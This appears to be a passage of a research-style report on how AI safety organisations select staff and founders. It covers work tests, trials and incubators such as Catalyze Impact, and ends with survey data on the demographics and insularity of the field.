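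The form's scores barely predicted how people did on the tasks, partly because those who failed the form never did the tasks, which narrowed the range of scores. Forms do seem to identify the weakest applicants. MATS found that its mentors almost never chose applicants with scores in the bottom tenths of those they reviewed, and its analysis recommends a cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile. Above such a cut-off, an employer has little reason to trust the form's ranking.

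Screening by application form wrongly rejects people whose ability doesn't show in their record, such as career changers and self-taught people. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by an applicant who had no machine-learning experience on their CV but won a place with OpenAI's safety team through MATS. An employer that required such experience would have missed them. Years of experience also have the lowest validity in the table.

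Careful marking makes application forms fairer with little extra work. ERA, which hired 31 people from 631 applicants for its 2023 fellowship on existential risks, decided afterwards that one person should mark the same question for every applicant, instead of marking whole applications one at a time. Mieux Donner's ratings had drifted, so it wrote down in advance what a 6 or an 8 would look like. When it marked five applications again a month later, no score changed significantly.

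When scores are added up, an exercise hardly affects who goes through if nearly everyone gets the same score on it, even if it is meant to count the most. Mieux Donner had this problem in its second stage. It had meant tasks to count for two-thirds of the score, and tests of personality and problem-solving for one-third. But candidates' test scores varied much more than their task scores, so the tests affected the ranking more than intended, and Mieux Donner had to cut their weight to a quarter.

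### Work tests

A work test shows how someone handles a sample of the job. It can give an outsider a chance to beat a candidate with a better CV, especially if the markers don't know who wrote each answer, as in Open Philanthropy's hiring round.

Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, used a paid work test in 2026 to staff a new alignment research team that works closely with Britain's AI Security Institute. According to *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026), Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, and marked the proposals anonymously. Candidates had to explain a gap in current AI safety research, how they would approach it, and how they would spread the results. The fees came to about $10,000 for what became a team of eight.

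Draganov, who leads the research, found the work test and references the most informative parts of the process. He thinks he would have judged research ability about as well without the interviews. His account covers only the team's first four months, which is too short a time to show how good their research is, so it reflects his confidence in the people he chose.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a test of coding, not research, with their mentors' later ratings of them. A random successful applicant had a higher score than a random unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those who joined the fellowship, people with higher scores did not get better ratings from their mentors, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts.

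MATS's analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The data don't quite support this, because here too only people who got in have ratings. A pass mark would still make sense, but there is little reason to prefer a 600 to a 540. Some mentors evidently agree. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports scoring the maximum of 600 without getting an offer, and knowing people who got in with 480.

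MATS has also tried a test of research taste, which 393 applicants took. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the results predicted mentors' choices about as well as the main application score did. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. Nobody knows yet whether the test predicts good research.

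Good tests take a long time to develop. Open Philanthropy borrowed some from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years. Muehlhauser found these fairer and more reliable than his own new test, which simulated evaluating a grant, but they were less like the job. A test can also reject people for what they haven't yet had a chance to learn. Arcadia's question about gaps in the field is reasonable for a researcher who must start work next month, but a strong physicist who only recently began reading about AI safety would probably do badly on it. Sackett and colleagues point out that work tests and knowledge tests don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after they join.

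### Interviews and references

Interviews let an employer ask follow-up questions and see how a candidate responds to disagreement. Arcadia used them mainly to judge whether people would fit in. That is understandable in a team of eight, but an unstructured interview produces a general impression of fit, which puts candidates who are nervous or from a different culture at a disadvantage. A structured interview is better and takes little extra effort. The interviewer can ask everyone to describe a project they abandoned and why, and decide beforehand what a good answer contains. Mieux Donner also spent about 70 minutes working alongside each of its 27 remaining candidates, which is closer to the job than an interview.

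Checking references takes little of the employer's time, but the candidate may have to ask someone for a favour. In a discussion of *Takeaways from EAF's hiring round*, one reader noted that applicants don't want to ask a senior person for a reference unless the employer is seriously considering them. Another thought references could greatly improve the decision about whom to invite to a trial. Employers can address both points by asking for references just before the trial. They should be flexible about whom they contact, because some good candidates haven't told their current manager that they are looking for another job.

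### How long a trial should last

A trial shows whether someone can keep a project going, use criticism and get on with colleagues, which no four-hour test can show. The employer has to pay a salary and, more importantly, set aside a supervisor's time.

Some of the employers MATS interviewed found three months too short, while others asked for four-week trials. The latter thought they could assess four to five times as many people, and accepted that the trials would produce little research. The two groups were trying to learn different things. A month may show whether somebody can work in a particular team, but it can't show whether they will choose a good second project when the first one fails.

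The formula for pool size helps to compare long and short trials. Suppose a supervisor can look after one trialist at a time and the organisation wants to hire one person. A year has room for four trials of three months or 13 of four weeks. The expected maximum is 1.03 for four people and 1.67 for 13. If the long trial has a validity of 0.7, the top scorer of the four can be expected to be about 0.72 standard deviations above average. The short trials do better as long as their validity is above 0.43, which is more than a third lower than that of the long trial.

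This makes short trials look somewhat better than they are, because an employer invites its most promising candidates first and the thirteenth candidate will usually be weaker than the fourth. Muehlhauser also doubted, from experience, that Open Philanthropy could judge most candidates in less than four to six weeks, even with better methods. A month is probably long enough to judge an engineer who will run experiments that others have designed, but probably too short for a research lead. An employer might do better to offer a research lead a fixed-term contract of six months or a year.

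### What applying costs the candidate

Tests and trials take up the time of candidates who are not hired. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had about 145 applicants for one job, according to its *Hiring retrospective*. It gave 24 of them a two-hour test and five an 11-hour trial, which took 103 hours of candidates' time in total. The test alone would have taken about 290 hours if every applicant had taken it at the start. *On failing to get EA jobs*, by a candidate who had been rejected many times, recommends that employers keep the first stage short for this reason and demand more time only as a candidate's chances improve.

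Paying applicants makes a test fairer, but a parent or someone with a full-time job may still struggle to find four free hours in a row. Offering a choice of dates and splitting the test into shorter parts both help. A three-month trial is a much bigger obstacle, since most people would have to leave their job to do it. Open Philanthropy offered trialists a salary, health insurance, help with housing and moving, and three months' severance pay if it didn't hire them. That removed much of the financial risk, but moving could still mean a partner leaving a job or a child changing schools. About 40% of its applicants, and 30% of the 58 best performers, would also have needed a visa to work in the United States.

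Fewer than 1% of Open Philanthropy's applicants explicitly withdrew, which Muehlhauser took as a sign that the demanding process had driven away fewer good people than he had feared. But the figure excludes anyone who read about the three-month trial and never applied. Even though its process took only about six hours, Mieux Donner lost a number of qualified candidates, mostly before the main tasks and mainly because they had found another job. It sometimes took almost three weeks to reply, which it calls the worst part of the round.

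Employers could save candidates a lot of time by sharing results. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a post about experienced professionals entering the field, suggested joint recruitment, shared lists of people who have already qualified, and lower-commitment ways to test fit. But a common test would give candidates more reason to rehearse. Draganov shares Arcadia's test only privately because he fears candidates elsewhere might have months to prepare for it.

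### Applications written with AI

AI models can now write a competent answer to most questions on an application form. About one in six of Mieux Donner's applications contained unedited AI text, though fewer than 2% consisted entirely of it. Mieux Donner deducted a few points for an awkward phrase and many for a straight copy. Of the 66 applications that lost points, 18 (27%) passed the first stage, compared with 45% of all applications.

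Mieux Donner allowed candidates to use AI. It first ran each question through the leading models and set its marking scale so that a typical ChatGPT answer would get about 5 out of 10. Candidates who used AI well could score higher. The method needs constant upkeep, because newer models could answer some questions that had worked in an earlier round. The charity expects it to become steadily harder to find half-hour tasks that a talented person can do but a model can't.

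MATS's analysis found that applicants whose text was flagged as machine-written by a detection program did worse, although the programme had no clear rule on AI use. The analysis recommends an explicit policy. Without one, scrupulous applicants go without help that others use, and applicants who used AI only to correct their English may lose a place for doing so.

Banning AI from a work test makes little sense if the employee will use it every day, and Draganov considers a written proposal close to what research now involves. But an interviewer can no longer tell from a proposal written at home whether the idea was the candidate's own. The interviewer can find out fairly easily by asking the candidate to defend the proposal and then change it in response to a new result. Most of the studies behind the validity figures predate AI tools, so a test done at home may now predict performance less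 well than the table suggests.

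## How founders are chosen

Most founders need other people's money, so they are largely chosen by funders and by incubators, which are programmes that select prospective founders and help them find partners, money and advice. Work tests and trial periods help employers fill existing jobs, but founders create their own. Founders also hire everyone else and have no manager to check their plans, so a badly chosen founder can do more damage than a badly chosen employee.

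### Why few people qualify

In 2023, Ben Snodin came to think that not everyone who has built a successful company can build a safety organisation. He was then leading a team at the research non-profit Rethink Priorities that tried to launch projects to reduce existential risk from AI. That December he gave three reasons why such projects suit so few founders.

Most of the projects had no product and gave no quick feedback. Much of what entrepreneurs learn from experience is how to release something like an app, see whether people use it and change it within days, whereas the founder of a policy institute may never learn whether its advice was good. Founders also needed to know a lot about AI risk and to have contacts among the people who work on it. They had to be strongly motivated to reduce extreme risks because the projects had, in Snodin's view, an unusually high potential to be net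 harmful.

His team had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs who were new to effective altruism, but decided that they were much less suited to this kind of project. This reasoning fits policy groups and training programmes best. Business experience should count for more at a start-up that sells security software to AI developers, because its customers will soon complain if the software doesn't work. The team also often considered ideas, such as a new research agenda, that needed no founder because an existing organisation could take them on with the staff and reputation it already had.

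### Two early attempts

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had run into the same shortage of founders a few years earlier. Longtermists think protecting the distant future should be a priority, and the project tried to help them start organisations to deal with AI, engineered pandemics and similar dangers. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran it from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. Of the more than 250 possible founders who answered their survey, fewer than 25 had a strong record in both starting organisations and longtermist work, even though a year or two in a field such as AI safety could count as experience.

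In the autumn of 2020 the project gave ten people a ten-week, part-time fellowship. The fellows arrived without fixed plans and spent about 16 hours a week looking for ideas and testing them. One dropped out, and the other nine formed seven teams, five of which had only one member. Five teams applied to a panel of funders, which turned down two and made offers to three. One team accepted $53,000 for six months to study measures such as cleaner air and preparations for nuclear war, while the other two with offers found different things to do. None of the three offers was for a new AI safety organisation.

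The fellowship cost about $80,000 and took 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. Its organisers later admitted that their enthusiasm had given them blind spots, and that they hadn't challenged the fellows enough on the limits of their expertise.

Their next trial, in spring 2021, suggested that good ideas were scarce too. The organisers picked 15 ideas, found a respected person to act as patron for each, and approached 50 possible founders, of whom about a quarter applied. Only one idea reached the stage where its patron assessed candidates. With the others, the patron lost interest, or the idea turned out to need more work or more support than the project could promise. Experts told the organisers that the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out. If so, an incubator can't approve a list of ideas first and then look for people to match. The project closed soon afterwards,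 mainly because one of its own founders had left for another job, one was going to graduate school and the third didn't want to run it alone.

Snodin's team at Rethink Priorities began with about 300 ideas in 2023. It seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four and found a founding team for one. That project was a programme to prepare university students for careers in American policy, and it was due to start in January 2024. The team also ran an AI advocacy project itself. The search for ideas and founders took about 2.5 years of staff time, and the advocacy project took roughly another 0.4. The team chose among the ideas by scoring each on several criteria and adding up the weighted scores. Snodin doubted afterwards that this was the best method, because the results were close to the staff's first impressions and the staff had understood too little about each project to score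 it well.

He acknowledges that he has less evidence about founders. The team ran only one full search and found few candidates who knew much about careers in American policy, but it couldn't offer much financial security, which may have deterred the most experienced people.

Snodin's team moved away from incubation partly because money was harder to raise than it had expected. Funders weren't sure the field needed more projects, or that founders do well with ideas someone else gave them. They also doubted whether the team, which was fairly junior, would be good at finding strong founders.

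### Catalyze Impact's first 11 organisations

Fellowships were training more researchers than existing organisations could hire, so in 2023 Catalyze Impact proposed to help some of these researchers start their own. It wanted everyone on its programme to be ambitiously altruistic, to share its concern about AI risk and to be easy to work with. Researchers also needed a good record in academia or engineering, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research and a proposal that a panel of outside experts found promising. Generalists needed about two years of project management experience and strong problem-solving skills, and ideally had already started a successful company.

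Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*, the call for its 2024 pilot, set looser requirements. A generalist could now offer experience in finance, law or human resources, and needed only as much knowledge of AI safety as a BlueDot course provides. Catalyze added a third type, the all-rounder with some of both sets of skills, and accepted people without a research plan if they were willing to join someone who had one. It also asked for a "scout mindset", a readiness to look for evidence against one's own views and change course. That is sensible to want in a founder whose project might turn out to be harmful, but it is much harder to check than two years of project management experience.

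According to Catalyze Impact (2025), more than 200 people applied to the winter 2024–25 programme and 11 organisations took part. Luthien turns research on AI control into tools that companies can use. TamperSec is developing a secure box that detects physical tampering with AI hardware, and More Light protects people who challenge a frontier AI company from inside it. Netholabs, a less obvious choice, records the brain activity of mice in the hope of simulating whole brains. Eight of the 11 were non-profits or expected to become non-profits, and three were companies.

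Catalyze's count of organisations does not show that it was 11 times as productive as Snodin's team, because it includes every organisation that took part. TamperSec's founder, for example, had been working full time since September 2024, before the programme began, and also had support from other programmes. Participants estimated that Catalyze had brought their plans forward by 11 months on average, but they could not know how they would have done without it. Some were also writing testimonials for the programme while hoping its donors would fund them.

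Catalyze's original plan set firmer targets. It wanted at least 30% of its organisations, or four of the 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year, and it hoped for about four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years. Some months after the pilot, it highlighted three promising organisations that had raised $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 from its circle of donors. These sums are far below $1 million, though they may have grown since. Catalyze itself had raised only about $130,000 for the pilot by mid-2024, compared with the $635,000 budgeted in the plan.

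Coordinal Research, the second of those examples, has since closed. Its founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, each came to Catalyze with an organisation for automating safety research. They merged the two, so the 11 organisations had become ten even before Coordinal closed. Mehta, who published an account of the failure in May 2026, says they raised $125,000 in all. The main investor turned both founders down when they presented their plans at Catalyze, but changed its mind after a contact at a shared office reintroduced them.

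Early in 2026 Mehta asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million to run the organisation for a year. It declined in April, saying that he didn't have enough research experience. Yet he fitted Catalyze's description of a technical founder, having been a postdoctoral researcher in computer science and a MATS fellow.

There were problems besides Mehta's experience. He says he was trying to be a research engineer, a cloud engineer and a manager at once, and that he rarely showed anyone his work because he never thought it was ready. AI companies also kept releasing tools that did what his did. Most start-ups fail, so one closure is weak evidence about how well Catalyze selects founders.

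### Finding a co-founder

Catalyze tried to match researchers with generalists because each usually lacks the other's skills. Ryan Kidd, who gave it a grant from the money he distributes on the funding site Manifund, noted that most MATS fellows had never started anything and knew few suitable partners. In the pilot, participants worked on joint projects online in November and December, then decided whether to commit to a partner. Catalyze assessed each pair before inviting them to London for January.

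The matching had mixed results. Seven of the 11 organisations on Catalyze Impact's own list have only one founder. Nine of the 16 founders listed have a co-founder, close to the target of three in five, but some of them may have known each other beforehand.

Mehta had three co-founders in little more than a year. He met the first through Catalyze, and they parted in January 2025. He parted from Thibodeau in October and from a third co-founder after about three months. He wishes he had trusted his doubts sooner or worked alone from the start, and thinks the advice to find a co-founder is partly meant to protect funders. It makes sense for funders, since an organisation with two founders can survive the loss of one, but founders who separate have to unwind their agreements about shares and intellectual property.

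Patrick Gruban (2022) gives an unusually detailed account of how potential founders choose each other. He was one of six people who wanted to found a start-up proposed by Beth Barnes, now head of METR, to supply better human data for alignment research, such as people's ratings of AI answers. The six designed their own selection process, which took seven weeks.

The six participants started by answering about 50 questions for prospective co-founders and discussing their answers in pairs. Nobody ruled anybody out. For the next five weeks, each of them worked with a different partner for 45 minutes a week. The pairs made up small assignments in the first and third weeks, did another pair's assignments in the second and fourth, and planned their final meeting in the fifth. Then they met in London for a weekend. Two said at the start that they weren't planning to co-found anything at the moment.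 On Sunday morning, those present wrote down whom they would most like to work with and pasted their answers into a shared document at the same moment, so that nobody could adapt to the others. After more conversations, all six did this again. Three still wanted to be co-founders, and two of them preferred the same man. He chose one of them mainly because they had worked together before.

Participants rated the questionnaire 2.3 out of 5 for usefulness and the conversations in London 4.3. One explained that most answers to the 50 questions agreed, so they did little to distinguish between people who were all capable and shared the same aims. Several would rather have spent the weeks on real work for the start-up. Similarly, employers in the field say that when hiring, they learn most from having worked with someone.

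The pair dropped the idea about six weeks later, after interviewing the alignment researchers who would have been their customers. One participant thought the group's big mistake was choosing founders before anyone had done such interviews, since the group hardly knew what the job would involve. A few weeks of interviews would have been a small commitment, and doing them together would have tested two candidates' ability to work together better than any invented assignment.

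### Short runways, advisers and charters

Because a new safety project might do harm, the funders who dealt with the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project preferred to give an organisation enough money for a few months and check on it before giving more. They were more willing to back a risky project if its founders were unusually aware of the dangers, had trusted advisers who took an active part, and tried out risky steps on a small, temporary scale.

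The organisers said the grants to the fellows were small because the panel was unsure what the recipients would do, since two of the three offers were for open-ended plans rather than a particular venture. They said the panel had more money than it wanted to spend.

A made-up example shows when a short runway helps. Suppose a two-year project has a 70% chance of producing 20 units of benefit and a 30% chance of doing 40 units of harm, both at a steady rate. Its expected value is

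0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2

Now suppose the funder reviews it after six months and stops a harmful project four times out of five. By then the harmful version has done 10 units of damage, and it does the other 30 only if the reviewer misses the problem, so the expected harm falls from 40 to 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16. If raising money every few months also costs the founders a quarter of their useful output, the benefit falls from 20 to 15. The expected value is then

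0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 16 = +5.7

The review is clearly worthwhile. But if the founder does all 40 units of harm in the first month by giving a minister a lasting bad impression of the whole subject, the review comes too late to prevent any of it. The founders still lose a quarter of their output, and the expected value falls to 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 40 = −1.5. Early advice is more useful against that kind of harm than a later review.

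Short runways also influence what founders attempt. A reader of Catalyze Impact's early announcement, *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, pointed out that an organisation with six months of funding to explore new approaches may close if it picks an ambitious one, so it will probably do something more predictable. The reader suggested guaranteeing the people at least two years of support even if the organisation gets less. After spending $5,000 a month of his own savings while waiting for grant decisions, Mehta similarly came to think that a grant too small for the work may do more harm than good, since it keeps founders trying without letting them succeed.

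Another danger for Catalyze was that its founders would drift into making AI more capable. A reader of the same announcement said that all the leading AI companies seemed to have grown out of attempts to found safety organisations, and asked how Catalyze planned to prevent a repeat. Another reader disagreed, saying that Anthropic had intended from the beginning to build large models. The organisers replied that they would select founders for their commitment to reducing AI risk, help them choose a legal structure and write a charter that made such drift harder, and help them vet investors and board members.

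One reader proposed that Catalyze keep an option to buy each organisation for $1 billion. Catalyze could then buy a company worth $5 billion for $1 billion, so the owners would gain nothing from growth beyond $1 billion. This would deter founders motivated by greed, but neither an option nor a charter restrains founders who sincerely believe that a more capable model will make the world safer. Critics of the AI companies say the problem began with founders who believed this.

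Catalyze thought it was unlikely to speed up AI, but Kidd listed the possibility among his reservations when he gave it $15,000 in 2023. He recommended that it find an adviser with experience of judging research that can serve both safety and capabilities. The issue came up in the pilot, for example with Thibodeau's plan to automate safety research, which involved software that could presumably also automate capabilities research. He proposed to share some of the software only with people he had vetted, partly for safety and partly to protect his commercial advantage.

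### Whether caution turns good founders away

A commenter called An1lam thought the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's retrospective would discourage the people the field needed. Asking for experience in both longtermism and entrepreneurship seemed too strict to An1lam, because many founders of successful organisations had never founded one before. An1lam's example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford without having run an earlier version of it.

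An1lam agreed that projects could do harm but feared that funders were using this risk to justify refusing anything that might go wrong. In An1lam's view, funders should back projects with positive expected value, or at least ensure that their grants did more good than harm overall. An1lam also disagreed with the organisers' warning against copying Y Combinator, the best-known programme for new technology companies. The organisers had said that only a few hundred people might start longtermist organisations, compared with tens of thousands of ordinary entrepreneurs. An1lam replied that Y Combinator's own pool of founders had been smaller when the programme began, and that the programme had helped the pool to grow.

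Leung agreed with much of this. She said the organisers hadn't meant that founders must have experience, only that few people were ready to start something substantial immediately. She therefore favoured programmes to help others become ready. She wanted founders to show that they had thought about the harm their projects might do, not to avoid every project that carried a risk. She would support a project if its expected value was still high and its founder had found reasonable ways to reduce the risk, and she imagined that most funders in effective altruism would too.

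This leaves little disagreement in principle, but finding out whether funders behave as Leung imagined would require a record of the applications they rejected. A founder with no reputation may struggle to show a busy grantmaker that they have thought carefully, since it is easier to count years of experience or recognise an adviser's name.

Another commenter defended requiring founders to know the subject. When Dropbox started, nobody was an expert in storing files online, so its founders could become experts by doing it, and little would have been lost if they had failed. People who start work on AI or dangerous pathogens cannot safely learn that way. A third commenter had previously warned about accidental harm but agreed with most of An1lam's objection. This commenter cared less about preventing every mistake than about being able to close projects that turned out badly, and thought funders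 and advisers have more influence over that decision when they work closely with founders. On this view, cautious funders tend to overlook the risk that an eager beginner they refuse to fund may go ahead anyway, with nobody to talk them out of it.

### Kidd and Habryka on what founders need

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Kidd argued for founders mainly on the grounds that the field is growing too slowly. He wrote that applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50% a year, but the number of people working in AI safety research was growing by only 25%. At that rate the field would be six times its present size in eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large, which would require growth of about 33% to 78% a year over the same period, and he thinks only new organisations and training programmes can provide it.

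Kidd also thinks that people who worry about AI tend not to be founders by temperament. They are sceptical, averse to risk and fond of theory, while founders have to charm investors and release unfinished products. The field makes this worse by giving researchers more status and money than founders, and easier access to offices and advisers. He asked funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and career advisers to present founding one as a career in its own right.

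Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that more people should start organisations but thought the argument was weak. He considered the obvious examples of founders in AI safety to be the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, followed by those behind Mechanize. He argued that anyone who only wanted more people in the field could join a large organisation and help it recruit. In his view, the field needed founders who could judge which work was worth doing, and they needed their own strategic understanding because there was no market to correct them.

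Habryka thought the best organisations came from people who had written a lot and worked out their view of the problem while running them, though he admitted even this was not a great predictor. He wanted prospective founders to publish their thinking, or spend a long time learning from someone who did. If the field merely encouraged young people to start something in "AI Safety", he expected most of them to end up selling training environments to the big AI companies.

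Kidd answered with a different list of founders, including those of Redwood, METR, GovAI and BlueDot. He knew of only two companies of the kind Habryka feared that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would follow within a year or two. Kidd's count doesn't settle the matter, because it gives every organisation equal weight, and one company whose work Google reportedly valued at more than $1.5 billion could outweigh many small non-profits.

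Kidd's post cites successful founders who do research themselves, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Barnes of METR, as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige over building things. To Habryka, the same examples could show that researchers make better founders. A fair comparison would need to include organisations that failed, and neither Kidd nor Habryka offered one.

Another reader asked how anyone could recognise good strategic judgement. Habryka's test, public writing, at least gives funders something to examine, but it favours people who write well and enjoy arguing online. Kidd agreed that founders should discuss their ideas widely and was glad for them to post plans on LessWrong, but did not think this required original research. They are closer here than in the rest of the argument. Both would want a founder to put a plan in front of informed critics before asking for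 money. (They also disagreed about whether faster growth had lowered the quality of MATS fellows, which is a question about dilution.)

### What current programmes look for

Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley, will host three to six teams in its Founders Residency for six months from January 2027. Applicants need important work, a plan they have discussed critically with people who know the area, a reason why they in particular should build the organisation, a reason to do it in Berkeley, and references. Constellation doesn't require previous experience as a founder, and it considers people without a partner on the same terms as teams, so it avoids two of the rules that critics of earlier programmes disliked. But it expects most teams to have funding already, so a funder will usually have chosen them first.

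Halcyon Futures looks for people who have already succeeded at something else. Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* says it approaches "accomplished leaders", and *Founder Toolkit*, a list of programmes, says it finds them in business, policy and academia. Its head, Mike McCormick, used to be a partner in a venture capital firm that managed more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. He says Halcyon helped to launch more than 20 organisations in two years, and that they went on to raise over $300 million. These figures, if correct, far exceed anything Catalyze has reported, but they are his own, and leaders with established reputations might have raised much of the money anyway.

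Seldon Lab in San Francisco helps technically strong teams motivated by safety to build AI security companies. It planned to take five to ten teams for its second programme, from January to April 2026.

| Programme | Founders it looks for | What they need at the start | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | Researchers, generalists and all-rounders concerned about AI risk | No plan of their own | Possible partners, mentors, introductions to donors |
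| Constellation | Self-directed people suited to the particular project | A tested plan, usually with some funding | Office space, an adviser, introductions to funders |
| Halcyon Futures | Leaders from business, policy or academia | A record of achievement | Grants, investment, advice |
| Seldon Lab | Technically strong, safety-motivated teams | An idea for an AI security company | Early capital, help with choosing a problem and finding customers |

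LessWrong's *AI safety and entrepreneurship* confirms that Catalyze accepts founders who don't yet have an idea. Constellation sends them to a research fellowship instead. A beginner could therefore do both programmes in turn, but probably still couldn't join Halcyon by its main route.

Programmes for companies have to satisfy investors as well as select founders for their motivation, and these aims can conflict. Mehta took part in 5050, which helps scientists and engineers to build start-ups. He says that everyone in its AI safety group found that investors mostly wanted security software, and that founders who needed a lot of money had to give up much of what they had hoped to do for safety. Screening founders for concern about AI risk at the start can't prevent this, because the pressure comes later and affects sincere people too.

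In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, began looking for founders itself. Its *Project Tailwind* calls top talent the bottleneck and invites "philanthropic founders" who care more about solving large problems than about making large profits. Kidd had asked for something very similar the year before. Successful applicants can ask for more money whenever the work is going well, without waiting for the first grant to end, which partly addresses complaints about short runways. Coefficient Giving promises quick decisions, but automatically filters out proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems identify as machine-written.

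Coefficient Giving has also recruited talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a founder it later funds. Scouts will probably look first among people they already know, so the programme may reach fewer outsiders than a public call for founders suggests.

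## What recruiting from a narrow pool does to the field

AI safety organisations find many of their staff through fellowships, referrals and the communities that first worried about AI. Critics say this has left the field with too few ideas, shared blind spots and a poor reputation among some politicians. Defenders answer that people who already understand the problem save each other a lot of time, and that bringing in too many others too fast could weaken the field's judgement. Both sides have little evidence, and much of it comes from a single fellowship.

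### Who works in the field

One survey covers researchers' politics and personality as well as their age and sex, but it dates from early 2024. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, recruited nearly all the respondents through posts on LessWrong and offered to give $40 to charity for each researcher who answered. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that about 125 people took part and that most were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. The sample was 84% male, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. If both figures are right, about 7% of respondents were neither or didn't say.

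A survey advertised on LessWrong mainly reaches LessWrong readers, so it probably exaggerates how alike researchers are. One reader also suspected that busy senior people had skipped it. The company replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, and that 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation.

MATS has newer figures covering everyone who applied to its fellowship and stated their gender. The table uses the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. The last column shows the share of women among applicants who met the mentors' standard, which MATS had to estimate for the first two cohorts.

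| Cohort | Applicants who stated their gender | Women among them | Women among those who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 517 | 24% | 30% (14 of 47) |
| Summer 2025 | 845 | 27% | 21% (12 of 56) |
| Winter 2026 | 700 | 29% | 31% (21 of 68) |
| Summer 2026 | 1,373 | 31% | 28% (30 of 107) |

Across the four cohorts, 7.8% of the women and 8.2% of the men met the standard, so the mentors' choices explain very little of the imbalance. Most of it exists before anyone applies. In summer 2026 MATS also hid some applicant details from reviewers, which made no visible difference to how men and women fared. More than a third of that summer's applicants are missing from the gender figures, so the rise in the share of women could be partly due to the missing data.

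The people who chose and trained newcomers were much more heavily male than the newcomers, at least a few years ago. In winter 2023–24, MATS had four male fellows for every female fellow, but 12 male mentors for every female mentor.

Academic background may explain part of the gender imbalance. Among 719 applicants to MATS's summer 2024 and following winter programmes, interest in interpretability skewed most towards men and interest in governance most towards women. MATS suggested that this might reflect the disciplines each topic draws on, since about 80% of people in software engineering and physics are men, while about 60% of those in the humanities are women. If so, a fellowship might recruit more women simply by adding governance projects.

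Applicants have also become more educated. According to the table in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share at doctoral level rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. The summer 2026 figures don't account for a quarter of applicants, so they can't be compared with the earlier ones.

Ties to effective altruism are harder to measure. In the movement's own 2024 survey of 2,078 people, 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. About 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The AI safety workforce would probably look similar if the field still recruited mainly from this movement, but most effective altruists don't work on AI, and none of these surveys shows what share of safety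 staff belong to the movement today. Nationality is even less well documented. Lists of safety organisations miss many Chinese groups, so any count based on them would make the field look more Western than it is.

### Whether it narrows the field's ideas

Several scholars have argued that a workforce like this leaves out important ideas. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the study of existential risk rested on moral and technological assumptions that most people don't share. Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) that technologists alone should not decide which harms count. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues described how forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce each other, so that the community produces both its knowledge and the people who accept it.

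These critics make a good case that the field's founders shared unusual beliefs. It is harder to show that a different workforce would have reached different conclusions, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed with other people in it.

Co-authorship gives some idea of how separate the field is from its neighbours. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. If the groups were the same size and people picked co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be between the groups. But researchers in every field write mostly with people who study the same thing, so a comparison with another pair of neighbouring specialities would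 show whether this separation is unusual.

People in the field disagree more than outsiders tend to assume. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven respondents thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven more or less accepted the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, while two rejected it. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development, and one supported it.

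The interviewer had looked for people with a range of opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement, although nobody from MIRI was available, which would have the opposite effect. Everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI could be an existential risk, so the interviews show plenty of argument about how a catastrophe might happen and what to do about it, but not about whether one was possible.

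Eight of the 17 nonetheless called the field too insular, though they meant different things by it. Two thought the field had been too quick to dismiss people who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, even though both groups want independent audits and tests before release. Two wanted more contact with universities, because research that appears only on a forum gets less review. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, complained that computer scientists treat human values as a list everybody would accept, whereas social scientists see them as something people keep renegotiating. Holly Elmore of PauseAI suspected that the insularity was deliberate, and that rationalists had wanted to work only with people who thought like them.

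Four respondents also said that people in the field did not think for themselves enough. One of them said that people often don't realise they are deferring to others.

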